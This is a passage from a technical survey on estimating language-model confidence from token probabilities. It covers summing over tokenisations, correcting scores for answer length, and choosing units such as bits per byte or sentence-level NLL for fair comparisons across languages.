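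In *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, Cao and Rimell (2021) sampled splits from a tokenizer that assigns its own probability to each split. They found that a repeated word has a much higher perplexity if it is split differently than it was earlier in the document. Sampling became more accurate when they split every occurrence of a word the same way.

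Most large models use tokenizers without such probabilities. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, therefore drew splits using the language model. Their procedure cuts the text into blocks of roughly one word and lists up to 128 splits of the first block. The model scores each split, and the procedure picks one at random with probability proportional to its score. It then does the same for the next block, with the splits already chosen as context. Multiplying the probabilities of all the picks gives $Q$ for the finished split. They repeated the procedure 30 times per text.

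### How much the other splits add

The sum usually adds very little. Chirkova and colleagues compared the log-likelihood of the canonical split with that of all splits together, using GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. Most gaps were below 0.5%:

| Text | GPT-2 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, English | 0.45% | |
| Twitter posts, English | 1.56% | 1.32% |
| Transcribed speeches, English | 1.99% | 0.23% |
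| French | | 0.10% |
| Chinese | | 0.46% |
| Urdu | | 1.00% |
| Basque | | 1.31% |
| C++ code | | 0.98% |

The speeches had one of the largest gaps with GPT-2 and one of the smallest with BLOOM, so the gap depends on the model as well as the text. Cao and Rimell had found a similar pattern. Summing over splits hardly changed perplexity on text like the training data, but it lowered perplexity by up to 1.9% on scientific abstracts and 0.9% on German web pages.

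A gap of 0.5% makes almost no difference to a confidence score. For an answer of four tokens with probability 0.8 each, lowering the NLL by 0.5% raises the probability from 0.410 to 0.411. The penalty Lesci and colleagues measured was far larger, and summing over splits can't undo it, because if the vocabulary has no single token for a name, every split breaks the name into pieces.

For a few words, the canonical split is a poor guide to the word's probability, but this is hard to see in averages over long texts. Chirkova and colleagues grouped the words of English Wikipedia articles by how often their procedure would choose the canonical split. The chance was above 99.9% for 90% of the words, including "larger" and "resemble". It was below 50% for 0.7% of them, which were long, rare words such as "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic".

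Geh and colleagues report that the model Gemma put 47% of the probability of "tongueless" on the canonical split, which has three tokens, and 52% on "tongue" and "less". For the invented word "Hypnopaturist", the canonical split, "Hyp", "nop", "atu" and "rist", held 0.04% of the probability, while "Hyp", "no", "patu" and "rist" held 99.5%. Scoring the canonical split alone would make this word look 2,500 times less likely than it is.

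Such errors depend on how the software obtains the score. If it records the token probabilities while the model generates the text, it scores the split the model produced. If it saves only the text and scores it later, the tokenizer produces the canonical split, which may differ. Geh and colleagues found that models produce more non-canonical splits as their output gets longer, and that most of these occur in code and in languages other than English. Scoring saved text later is therefore riskiest for the languages that already have the highest token counts.

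A more accurate probability doesn't necessarily make a better score. Geh and colleagues tested three small models on multiple-choice questions, ranking the answers first by their canonical probability and then by an estimate of the marginal probability. Using the estimate raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points, depending on the model. The gain appeared with a limited number of samples, a number they tuned on other questions, and not once the estimate had converged. It therefore seems to come from giving extra weight to unusual splits rather than from a more accurate marginal probability. With 1,000 questions per dataset, differences of a point or two could also be partly due to chance.

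### Faster sums and canonical-only models

Importance sampling is slow because the model has to build each split token by token, whereas it can score an existing split in a single pass. Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) therefore avoid generation in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*. They observed that most of the probability outside the canonical split belongs to splits that nearly match it, for example because they cut one of its tokens in two. Their method lists all of these near matches, adds a random selection of other short splits, and sums the probabilities the model assigns to them. No split appears twice, so the total can never exceed the text's true probability, and a longer list can only bring it closer.

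On question answering, the new method was 1.4 to 36 times as fast as importance sampling with the same number of splits. It was usually more accurate too. Importance sampling gave a lower total in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Since the new method's total is never too high, the importance-sampling estimates in those cases must have been too low.

Better probability estimates didn't lead to more accurate answers. To see what information the non-canonical splits carry, Pohl and colleagues ranked answers by those splits alone and compared the results with ranking by the canonical split. The canonical split was more accurate in 12 of 15 comparisons, which covered five models and three sets of questions. With the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it reached 84.0%, against 67.5% for the others. Both Llama 2 models did slightly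 better without the canonical split on medical questions, but each dataset had only 250 questions. The non-canonical splits therefore contain some information about which answer is right, but less than the canonical split does.

Another approach treats the probability of non-canonical splits as an error to remove. They never occur in the training data, so any probability that the model gives them is wasted. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, propose several ways to take it back:

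- The local method checks every possible next token during generation, rules out those that would make the split non-canonical, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
- The global method divides the probability of each canonical split by $Z$, the chance that the model's complete output is canonical.
- A third method builds the local check into the model and then trains the model further, so that it can use its parameters for something other than learning which splits are canonical.

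They proved that the local and global methods can't worsen the model's fit to the true distribution. The improvement from the global method is exactly $-\log Z$, which is small if the model nearly always produces canonical splits. For Llama 3.1 8B on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the average NLL fell from 248.2 bits per text to 245.8 with the local method and 246.8 with the global one. On newspaper text, it fell from 161.5 to 160.1 with the global method and didn't change with the local one. These improvements are 1% or less, about the size of the gaps Chirkova and colleagues found.

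The global method divides the probabilities of all answers to a prompt by the same number, so it doesn't change their ranking, but the local method can. The local method also changes what the model writes, so an operator who adopts it has to set the thresholds again.

You can easily check whether a split is canonical by turning the tokens back into text, running the tokenizer on it, and seeing whether the same tokens come out. Guessing by eye is unreliable. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", even though its vocabulary contains both "Th" and "ing".

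### Unusual splits in the prompt

Non-canonical splits can also affect the answer itself if they occur in the prompt. This happens when engineers remove tokens from a trained model's vocabulary or replace its tokenizer, and an attacker can do it on purpose. Earlier experiments in English suggested that models cope well with such prompts. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested this in 27 languages on six benchmarks. They left the text of each prompt unchanged but split it at random, or into single characters. The table gives the average fall in accuracy relative to the canonical split:

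| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

English was among the most stable languages. Qwen3's accuracy in English stayed close to its accuracy with the canonical split even when the splits were very fine, while its accuracy in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian fell more. Languages with more tokens per word under the canonical split were generally more sensitive to other splits.

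Random splits usually have more tokens than the canonical one, so length alone might explain the loss. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one benchmark using only splits within 5% of the canonical length. Most of the loss remained, which suggests that models depend on where the boundaries fall, not just on the number of tokens.

The 27 languages don't include those with the highest token counts. Ghosh and Jyothi left Bengali, Tamil, Nepali, Armenian and five other languages out of the main comparison because Qwen3's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters, which leaves few other splits to test. They also tried to reduce the sensitivity by fine-tuning Qwen3 on English questions split in many different ways. Accuracy on random splits rose from 71.8% to 74.8%, but accuracy on canonical splits rose by about as much, so the relative loss stayed at around 8.6%.

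The study measured accuracy, not probabilities, so it doesn't show how a confidence score would change. But it gives a reason to distrust scores computed after an unusual split, because a model that answers less accurately when the token boundaries move probably also estimates token probabilities less well.

### Where a word ends

A different problem affects the probability of a single word. In languages that put spaces between words, most current tokenizers attach each space to the front of the next word. A token such as " mark" (with its space) therefore shows where a word begins but not where it ends. It could be the whole word "mark" or the start of "marker" or "marked", and its probability includes all of these cases. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, and Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose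 a Confound*, independently found that many linguistic studies had computed word probabilities without correcting for this.

Oh and Schuler use the words "mat" and "matron", which begin with the same token. Suppose the model gives " mat" a probability of 0.2, and the next token is "ron" with probability 0.7 or starts a new word with probability 0.3. Multiplying token probabilities gives 0.20 for "mat" and 0.14 for "matron", which add up to 0.34, although the model gave only 0.20 to all words starting with " mat". The correct probabilities are 0.06 for "mat" (0.2 × 0.3) and 0.14 for "matron", if a new word always follows "matron". The usual calculation therefore ranks the two words in the wrong order.

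The correction multiplies by the probability that the word ends where it should. Let $B$ be the set of tokens that begin a new word, together with the token that ends the text. For a word $w$ after a context $h$,

$$P(w \mid h) = P(\mathrm{tokens\ of\ } w \mid h) \times \frac{\sum_{s \in B} P(s \mid h, w)}{\sum_{s \in B} P(s \mid h)}$$

The denominator is the probability that the previous word had already ended. In the example, that probability is 1, and the correction for "mat" is 0.3. The calculation needs the probabilities of all tokens at two positions, but no additional pass through the model. If a provider returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, the result is only an approximation.

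The choice of $B$ also depends on what counts as the end of a word. If punctuation such as a comma can end a word, tokens that begin with punctuation belong in $B$. The first word of a text needs a slightly different formula because many tokenizers give it no leading space. In Chinese and Thai, a token can still be the start of a longer word, but no spaces mark where words end, so $B$ has to come from some other rule for dividing text into words.

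In a whole answer, most of these corrections cancel. The numerator for each word is the denominator for the next, so only the first denominator and the last numerator remain. Oh and Schuler accordingly found that their correction barely changes the probability of a complete text. For an answer, the last factor is the probability that the final word is complete. Including the end-of-answer token in the product accounts for this, but it also lowers the score of an answer that could have continued with an explanation. If "Paris" followed by a sentence about Paris is as good as "Paris" alone, the sum over $B$ is the better choice. The correction matters most when a system scores one name or number inside a longer answer, because then nothing cancels.

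Both teams used the corrected word probabilities to help predict how long people take to read each word. Pimentel and Meister found that the correction slightly improved the predictions, while Oh and Schuler found that it made them slightly worse. Oh and Schuler attribute the difference to the statistical models used. Neither result shows whether the correction makes a confidence score better at detecting wrong answers.

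Spaces can also cause trouble where the prompt meets the answer. If the prompt ends with "Answer: ", including the final space, and the software then appends "Paris", the space and "Paris" become separate tokens. In ordinary text, " Paris" is nearly always a single token, so the score is for a split that was rare in training. Moving the space from the end of the prompt to the start of the answer avoids this.

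### When to sum over splits

For most answers, the probability of the tokens that the model generated is close enough to the probability of the text. Summing over splits is worth considering for short answers that contain rare names, long technical terms or code, or that are in a language that was rare in the model's training data. Summing requires a model that can score any sequence of tokens, which usually means one with available weights.

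A sensible procedure starts with the cheapest check:

1. Record the token probabilities while the model writes, instead of splitting the finished text again.
2. Turn the answer back into text and run the tokenizer on it. If this produces different tokens, score the canonical split as well and add the two probabilities.
3. On a few hundred answers from each language and domain, add the splits that cut one canonical token in two. A four-token answer with five letters per token has at most 16 of these, and the model can score them all in one batch.
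4. Count how many answers move across the threshold as a result. If almost none do, drop the third step.

With a threshold of 0.75, if summing over splits raises probabilities by 2%, it changes the decision only for answers that scored between 0.735 and 0.75. If one answer in a hundred falls in that range, scoring 16 extra splits for every answer would change one decision in a hundred. Summing only for answers just below the threshold would take less computation, since adding splits can never lower a probability.

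## Correcting a score for the number of tokens in the answer

Summing over the ways to split an answer into tokens barely changes most probabilities, so a score still depends on how many tokens the answer has. If the negative log-likelihood (NLL) averages 0.1 nats per token, a 10-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.37 and a 50-token answer has one of 0.007. A system that sends low-probability answers to a person would send the longer answer at almost any threshold. Dividing each answer's total NLL by its number of tokens gives 0.1 for both.

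The division removes the effect of length only if the NLL is proportional to length. Often it isn't, because an answer's first choices settle much of what follows. Suppose the opening choice costs 1 nat and every token costs another 0.1:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = 1 + 0.1L \qquad\qquad \frac{\mathrm{NLL}}{L} = 0.1 + \frac{1}{L}$$

The sum of the tokens' negative log-probabilities rises with the length of the answer, while the average per token falls. A 5-token answer averages 0.30 nats per token (1.5 in total) and a 50-token answer averages 0.12 (6 in total), so the longer answer looks less certain by the sum but more certain by the average.

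### Early tests on translation and speech

Translation researchers knew that summed probabilities favour short outputs, and dividing by length was a common remedy when Malinin and Gales tested it in 2020. They trained groups of ten translation models and six speech recognizers, and compared how well the summed and averaged NLL identified bad outputs.

They measured this with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). To calculate it, rank the outputs by uncertainty, remove the most uncertain first, and plot the average quality of the remaining outputs against the share removed. A useful score makes this curve rise quickly. The ratio compares the area under the curve, $A$, with the areas for a random order and for an ideal order that removes the worst outputs first:

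$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{score}} - A_{\mathrm{random}}}{A_{\mathrm{ideal}} - A_{\mathrm{random}}}$$

With areas of 0.70 for the score, 0.60 for the random order and 0.80 for the ideal one, the PRR is 0.5. A perfect ranking gets 1, a random one gets 0, and a ranking that removes good outputs first gets a negative value. Unlike AUROC, the ratio can handle graded quality, such as a translation that is partly right. (Malinin and Gales replaced the removed outputs with correct ones instead of dropping them, which leads to a similar ratio.)

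Dividing by length helped on every test of this kind. The PRR rose from 0.31 to 0.47 on English-to-German news, from 0.56 to 0.69 on audiobook recordings, and from 0.27 to 0.67 on recorded meetings. The quality measure probably contributed to these gains. For speech, it was the word error rate, which divides the number of errors by the number of words. This is an average, so a score that is also averaged over length is a natural match for it.

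Malinin and Gales also tested whether the scores could detect unfamiliar input, and found one exception. They gave French sentences to the English-to-German model, which should have been less certain about French than about English. The summed NLL had an AUROC of 0.51, no better than guessing. The averaged NLL had an AUROC of 0.22, so the model usually looked more certain about French. This happened because the model copied much of the French into its output and gave the copied tokens high probabilities. Malinin and Gales suggest that a long sentence is more likely to contain a token that the model fails to copy, which raises the sum sharply but has little effect on the average. The model also usually looked more certain about German input than about English, with an AUROC of 0.37 for the sum and 0.35 for the average. A multilingual monitor could fail in the same way whenever a model repeats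 the user's text instead of translating it.

### Fitting a line instead of dividing

In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly the common scores still depend on length. They fitted a straight line to each score against output length, using 2,000 examples from each of several datasets. The table gives the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B on translation from German, one-sentence summaries of BBC articles (XSum), and grade-school arithmetic problems (GSM8K). Lengths and scores are normalized. In the first three rows, a positive slope means that longer outputs look less certain.

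| | Translation | Summaries | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed NLL | 0.445 | 0.142 | 0.418 |
| NLL per token | -0.076 | -0.261 | -0.109 |
| Mean token entropy | -0.113 | -0.283 | -0.098 |
| Quality of the output | -0.027 | 0.062 | -0.277 |

Dividing by length reversed the trend in all three tasks. For summaries, the reversed trend was steeper than the uncorrected one.

The last row shows why a score shouldn't always be independent of length. Longer arithmetic solutions are wrong more often, which Vashurin and colleagues attribute to harder problems needing more steps. For arithmetic, the summed NLL therefore slopes in the right direction, while the two averaged scores slope in the wrong direction.

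Their correction has four steps:

1. Collect answers from the system and record the score $u$ and the length $|y|$ of each one. This step doesn't require knowing which answers are right.
2. Fit the line $\hat{u} = \alpha|y| + \beta$ by least squares.
3. For each new answer, subtract the value on the line from the score. The difference, called the residual, shows how uncertain the answer is compared with others of its length.
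4. If quality depends on length, fit a second line $\hat{q} = \delta|y| + \gamma$ to answers of known quality, and subtract it as well:

$$u_{\mathrm{corrected}} = u - \hat{u} - \hat{q}$$

The second line is subtracted because $u$ measures uncertainty and $q$ measures quality. If longer answers are worse, $\hat{q}$ falls with length, so subtracting it makes long answers look less certain again.

Here is the calculation for four invented answers. The least-squares line through them is $\hat{u} = 0.2 + 0.1|y|$.

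| Answer | Tokens | NLL | NLL per token | Value on the line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 4 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.6 | -0.3 |
| C | 6 | 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| D | 8 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.0 | -0.1 |

All three scores rank B as the most certain answer, but they rank the others differently. The least certain answers are C and then D by the summed NLL, A and then C by the average, and C and then A by the residual. The residual ranks A as less certain than D because A is slightly less certain than expected for a two-token answer, while D is slightly more certain than expected for an eight-token one.

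Now suppose that accuracy falls with length along the line $\hat{q} = 1 - 0.05|y|$. Subtracting $\hat{q}$ from the residuals gives -0.8 for A, -1.1 for B, -0.4 for C and -0.7 for D. D is less certain than A, as it was under the summed NLL.

The result of the fourth step depends on the units. If accuracy is in percent, $\hat{q}$ runs from 90 for A to 60 for D, so the residuals hardly matter and the corrected score ranks the answers purely by length. Dividing both the scores and the quality values by their standard deviations before fitting the lines guards against this.

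A straight line also corrects only the average score at each length. The sum of many token scores varies more than the sum of a few, so the residuals of long answers are more spread out. If tokens vary independently, the spread grows in proportion to the square root of length. Suppose the residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 at 4 tokens, and therefore 1.0 at 100 tokens. A threshold of 0.5 would then flag 0.6% of the short answers and 31% of the long ones, even though both groups have an average residual of zero. Dividing each residual by the spread at its length would correct this, but Vashurin and colleagues didn't do this.

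### How much the correction gains

Vashurin and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on all three tasks, and with EuroLLM 9B on translation only. They used eight translation test sets, all into English from Czech, French, German, Russian, Finnish or Lithuanian. They used only the first line for translation and both lines for summaries and arithmetic.

On translations graded by COMET, a neural network, the correction raised the PRR by an average of 0.09 for the summed NLL, 0.05 for the NLL per token and 0.08 for mean token entropy. The gains were largest where length had distorted the scores most. For Llama's translations from Finnish, the PRR of the summed NLL rose from 0.19 to 0.47. The NLL per token had almost no length trend on that dataset, and its PRR stayed at 0.52. When XCOMET graded the translations instead, the best corrected score for Finnish was slightly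 worse than the best uncorrected one in all three models.

On arithmetic, by contrast, the correction added 0.09 to the PRR of the NLL per token and 0.08 to that of mean token entropy, but did not change that of the summed NLL on average. With Gemma, for example, the PRR of the NLL per token rose from 0.25 to 0.36, while that of the summed NLL stayed at 0.30. The averaged scores probably improved because the second line restored the link between length and errors, which the summed NLL already had. For summaries, the gains were between 0.01 and 0.03.

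Using only the first line for translation assumes that quality doesn't depend on length. Vashurin and colleagues describe the slopes for translation quality as close to zero and mostly not significant, but 45 of the 72 slopes they list have p-values below 0.05. Most of the slopes are small, but on one of the German datasets, COMET scores for Llama fell with length at a slope of -0.176, which is steeper than the trend in the NLL per token that the method was meant to remove. These quality trends may come partly from graders that are biased by length. An operator with some graded answers should check the quality trend before leaving out the second line.

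Vashurin and colleagues also tried curves instead of a straight line. For Llama, on all eight translation datasets graded with COMET, a quadratic curve matched or slightly improved on the line for the summed NLL but lowered the PRR of mean token entropy. A cubic curve did about as well as the line for mean token entropy. The straight line is therefore a reasonable default, but they warn that it may be too simple for dialogue or multi-step reasoning, where uncertainty can rise and fall within an answer.

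### When length predicts errors

In long mathematical solutions, dividing by length can remove most of the useful signal. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, present a method that makes small random changes to a model's weights and measures how uncertain each token becomes. They add up these values without dividing by length. To check that choice, they tried several scores both ways and also ranked solutions by length alone, treating shorter ones as more likely to be right. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.2 1B on competition problems (MATH500), grade-school problems (GSM8K) and a harder mixed collection (DeepScaleR):

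| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed NLL | 0.794 | 0.737 | 0.826 |
| NLL per token | 0.554 | 0.690 | 0.538 |
| Length alone | 0.763 | 0.657 | 0.787 |

On the two harder collections, the NLL per token was only a little better than guessing, and the token count alone was far better, so most of the summed NLL's performance there could have come from length. On GSM8K, the NLL per token beat length alone and the summed NLL beat both, so the token probabilities and the length each seem to have contributed. The TokUR score also performed worse when divided by the number of tokens, with its result on MATH500 falling from 0.806 to 0.571.

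Summing made a different score, Self-Certainty, much worse. Self-Certainty measures how far the model's distribution at each position is from an even spread over the vocabulary, so higher values mean more confidence. Each token adds a positive amount to the sum, which makes long solutions look more certain. On MATH500, the score's AUROC was 0.712 when the sum was divided by the number of tokens and 0.238 when it wasn't. Reversing the second ranking would give 0.762, almost exactly the result for length alone, so the undivided sum was little more than a token count with the wrong sign. It therefore helps to check whether a score measures confidence or doubt before summing it over tokens.

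The results for mathematics and speech may differ because errors are judged differently in the two tasks. A mathematical solution is right only if its final answer is right, and one bad step can make it wrong. If a solution has ten independent steps and each is right with probability 0.95, the whole solution is right with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. This is a product, like the sequence probability. For a speech transcript, a word error rate of 5% means the same quality at any length, so an average fits better.

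Whether to divide by length also depends on which answers the system compares. Zhang and colleagues did divide their score by length when they used it to choose among many solutions to the same problem, to avoid a bias from differing lengths. Across different problems, a long solution often means a hard problem, but solutions to the same problem share its difficulty, so length should be a weaker sign of which one is right.

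A monitor that relies on length passes short wrong answers. It can also fail after a change unrelated to accuracy, such as an instruction to write more briefly. And if the same solution takes three times as many tokens in another language, a rule based on token count would treat the problem as harder in that language.

Dividing by length may make little difference for short answers. *UMPIRE* (Lau, Dao and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images, audio and video. Its score combines the differences in meaning among several sampled answers with the average of $1-p$, where $p$ is the sequence probability of each answer. On five sets of questions about images, replacing $p$ with the geometric mean of the token probabilities changed the AUROC by at most 0.010. It fell from 0.882 to 0.875 on one set and rose from 0.822 to 0.825 on another. The expected calibration error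 changed more, but in no consistent direction. It rose from 0.038 to 0.062 on the first set and fell from 0.042 to 0.019 on a third. A threshold tuned on one version of the score may therefore not suit the other, even if both rank the answers almost equally well.

This is weaker evidence about token probabilities alone, because the part of the score that measures differences in meaning doesn't depend on length normalization and may hide some of its effect. The answers also had few tokens, and the study doesn't cover one-word answers that take six tokens, as they can in some languages.

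Lau and colleagues recommend the plain sequence probability for short answers and the geometric mean for long ones, partly for numerical reasons. They tested solutions that averaged 1,740 tokens, and at that length even a probability of 0.99 per token gives a product of about 0.00000003, so $1-p$ is practically 1 for every answer, right or wrong. The NLL doesn't have this problem, because the logarithms of very small probabilities still differ clearly. The recommendation therefore doesn't conflict with the results for summed NLL in mathematics. Lau and colleagues reported only the normalized version of their own score for these long solutions, so their experiment doesn't show how much normalizing helped.

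### One line for all languages or one for each

Fitting a single line to answers in several languages assumes that an extra token adds the same amount to the NLL in each language. But that amount depends on why a language needs more tokens. In a perfect model, the extra tokens would leave the total NLL unchanged, but the splitting penalty that Lesci and colleagues measured suggests that some of them raise the total in real models.

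In the perfect case, each of three answers has the same content and the same NLL in two languages but takes twice as many tokens in the second. The least-squares line for NLL through all six answers is $0.4375 + 0.0375|y|$.

| Answer | Language | Tokens | NLL | Residual from the shared line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | First | 5 | 0.5 | -0.13 |
| Short | Second | 10 | 0.5 | -0.31 |
| Medium | First | 10 | 1.0 | 0.19 |
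| Medium | Second | 20 | 1.0 | -0.19 |
| Long | First | 15 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Long | Second | 30 | 1.5 | -0.06 |

An answer and its translation had the same summed NLL, but the correction makes the version in the second language look more certain. With a threshold of zero on the residual, the medium and long answers in the first language go to a person, while all three answers in the second go out automatically. Dividing by token count has the same flaw, since it gives every answer in the second language half the score of its translation.

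If each extra token instead adds as much to the NLL as any other, the NLLs in the second language are 1, 2 and 3. All six answers then lie on the line $0.1|y|$, so correcting with this shared line removes the gap completely. Real languages probably fall between these two cases, and we can't tell where from the token counts alone.

Fitting a separate line to each language removes the gap in both cases, but it also removes differences the score should show. A least-squares line makes the average residual zero in the data used to fit it, so the average is zero in both languages even if the model is right 90% of the time in English and 60% in Yoruba. A single threshold would then send roughly the same share of answers in each language to a human reviewer, and a larger share of the unreviewed answers would be wrong in Yoruba than in English.

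The second line can restore the difference if the operator also fits it separately for each language. Its constant $\gamma$ then reflects the language's overall accuracy, and its slope $\delta$ reflects the effect of length within that language. This requires graded answers in every language, which are hardest to get for the languages with the highest token counts. The operator also needs to scale the scores and quality values the same way in all languages, because dividing by a separate standard deviation for each language would change the size of the restored difference.

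Vashurin and colleagues don't settle which approach works better. They report results for one dataset at a time, and all their translations are into English, so the output always has the same fertility for a given model. Their slopes do seem to depend on more than language. For Gemma's translations from Russian, the slope of the summed NLL was 0.377 on one dataset and 0.631 on the other. A line fitted to news in one language may therefore not suit contracts in that language.

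Small samples limit how finely an operator can divide the data. Suppose that residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5 and answer lengths have a standard deviation of 3 tokens. With 50 answers, the 95% margin of error on the slope is about 0.05, half the size of a true slope of 0.1. With 2,000 answers, it is about 0.007. For a language with only 50 answers, it is safer to use the slope from a language with a similar number of tokens per word, fit only the constant $\beta$, and re-estimate the slope as more answers arrive. Measuring length in bytes or characters instead of tokens would make the fit less dependent on the tokenizer, but the number of bytes or characters needed to express the same content also differs between scripts.

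## Choosing a unit for comparing scores between languages

Dividing an answer's negative log-likelihood by its length in words, characters or bytes makes the denominator independent of the tokenizer. But translations of the same text also differ in how many words, characters and bytes they have, so each of these units can create a gap in scores between languages.

Suppose a model gives two translations of a sentence the same probability, so each has an NLL of 20 nats (28.9 bits). The first is in Latin script and has 10 tokens, 8 words, 40 characters and 40 bytes. The second has 30 tokens, 5 words, 36 characters and 100 bytes, because most of its characters take three bytes.

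| Unit | First translation | Second translation |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 2.0 nats (perplexity 7.4) | 0.67 nats (perplexity 1.9) |
| Word | 2.5 nats | 4.0 nats |
| Character | 0.72 bits | 0.80 bits |
| Byte | 0.72 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Whole sentence | 20 nats | 20 nats |

The second translation looks more predictable per token or per byte, and less predictable per word or per character. Only the sentence-level NLL, in the last row, shows that the model gave both translations the same probability. This score isn't divided by length, but comparing it between languages requires two texts with the same meaning.

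Bits per character and bits per byte are the NLL in bits divided by the number of characters or bytes. Researchers often use them to compare models with different tokenizers on the same text, because those counts are the same for every model. Comparing languages is harder. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), which plots bits per byte for six languages, warns that the level of each curve reflects the encoding as well as the language. *The Script Tax* (Dixit and Dixit, 2026) uses bits per character to compare the same content in two spelling systems, one of which took about 3.4 times as many tokens per word. Bits per character doesn't divide by the token count, but the comparison is fair only if both spellings use about the same number of characters.

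### Why text split into bytes looks predictable

A low perplexity per token can be misleading for Hindi, which is written in the Devanagari script. Each Devanagari character is encoded as three bytes. The first byte is always the same, the second has two possible values, and the third mostly determines which character it is. If a tokenizer has no merges for the script, the model predicts these bytes one at a time, and it can learn this pattern without learning any Hindi. Suppose the next character has an NLL of 2 nats, made up of 0.1 for the first byte, 0.2 for the second and 1.7 for the third. The perplexity per character is 7.4, but the perplexity per token is 1.9 because the first two bytes were easy to predict.

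*Apples to Apples?* (2026), a comparison of ways to score models across languages, gives a real example. It tested GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English, on translations of the same sentences:

| Language | Perplexity | NLL per sentence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 49.77 | 99.34 |
| Chinese | 32.83 | 277.67 |
| Russian | 9.45 | 248.56 |
| Arabic | 12.22 | 251.00 |

GPT-2 has its best perplexity in Russian and its worst in English. But when choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, it was right 97% of the time in English and 43% in Russian, compared with 50% for guessing. The figures imply about 25 tokens per sentence in English and 110 in Russian, so the Russian average includes many more easy predictions. A monitor that used the NLL per token could therefore give its highest confidence scores in the languages where the model performs worst.

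### Fifty models trained on the same content

A production model usually has far more training data in some languages than in others, which makes it hard to tell a biased unit from a real difference in quality. *Apples to Apples?* avoids this by training small models on one language each, using the same translated material, mostly film and television subtitles. The ten languages were Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Korean, Polish, Russian and Turkish. Each language had about 2.3 million training sentences and five models, with vocabularies of 8,192 to 81,920 entries.

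The study scored all 50 models on parallel text and checked whether each score could be predicted from a count of units. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 or -1 if two rankings match or are exactly reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated. These are the results on FLORES-200:

| Score | Count | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Tokens | -0.93 | below 0.001 |
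| NLL per token | Tokens | -0.93 | below 0.001 |
| Bits per byte | Bytes | -0.94 | below 0.001 |
| Bits per character | Characters | -0.81 | 0.008 |
| Sentence-level NLL | Tokens | -0.19 | 0.19 |
| Sentence-level NLL | Bytes | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Sentence-level NLL | Characters | -0.38 | 0.28 |

Dividing a score by the number of units in a text made texts with more units look more predictable. Models with small vocabularies had the best perplexities in every language, because they split the text into more tokens. Chinese consistently ranked last on bits per byte and bits per character, because it needs relatively few bytes and characters to express the same content. A sixth score, the mean reciprocal rank, uses the correct token's position in the model's list of candidates instead of the token's probability. It was also better for models with small vocabularies, which have fewer candidates.

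Dividing by length produces part of this pattern automatically. If all ten languages had the same total NLL, dividing by the number of bytes would rank them exactly by their byte counts. The correlations therefore show that total NLL varied little between languages compared with the counts. The study found no significant link between sentence-level NLL and length, but the correlations with bytes and characters rest on only ten languages, which is too few to rule out a moderate link. With ten languages, a correlation of -0.38 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about -0.8 to 0.3.

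The pattern was similar on two other test sets and in six larger models trained on about 400 million words each of Arabic, Chinese and English. Rankings by sentence-level NLL changed more from one test set to another than rankings by the other scores did. *Apples to Apples?* treats this variation as an advantage, because the other rankings were stable mainly for the wrong reason. The variation also means that a comparison made on news may not hold for subtitles or contracts.

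The last experiment used nine multilingual models, including BLOOM, whose documented training data is 31.3% English and 18.3% Chinese, with no Russian. If more data leads to better predictions, BLOOM should do best in English, then Chinese, and worst in Russian. Perplexity ranked Russian first, and bits per byte ranked Chinese last. Only sentence-level NLL gave the expected order. This is better evidence than the correlations because it checks the ranking against something other than the counts.

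*Apples to Apples?* presents these results partly as a reply to a survey by Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026), *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, which it describes as recommending bytes and characters as fairer units. The survey's wider conclusion doesn't depend on those units. Shani and colleagues found that gaps between languages often shrink when researchers equalize segmentation, encoding and training data, which suggests that much of some languages' apparent difficulty comes from how engineers build models.

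### The objection that equal meaning isn't enough

Comparing sentence-level NLL between languages is fair only if sentences with the same meaning should have the same probability. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) dispute that assumption in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*. A language model learns how likely a string of words is, not how much it means. A plain sentence and an unusual paraphrase can have the same meaning and very different probabilities, so a comparison between two languages depends on the translator's choice of wording.

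The test used about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four German versions: two independent translations and a paraphrase of each that changed the wording as much as possible. Small models trained on European Parliament proceedings scored the sentences. A sentence counted as consistent if all four German versions scored above the English one or all four scored below it. Between 47% and 52% of the sentences were inconsistent, depending on the score and model. Ranking the five versions at random would have made 60% inconsistent, so a single sentence gave little indication of which language was easier to predict.

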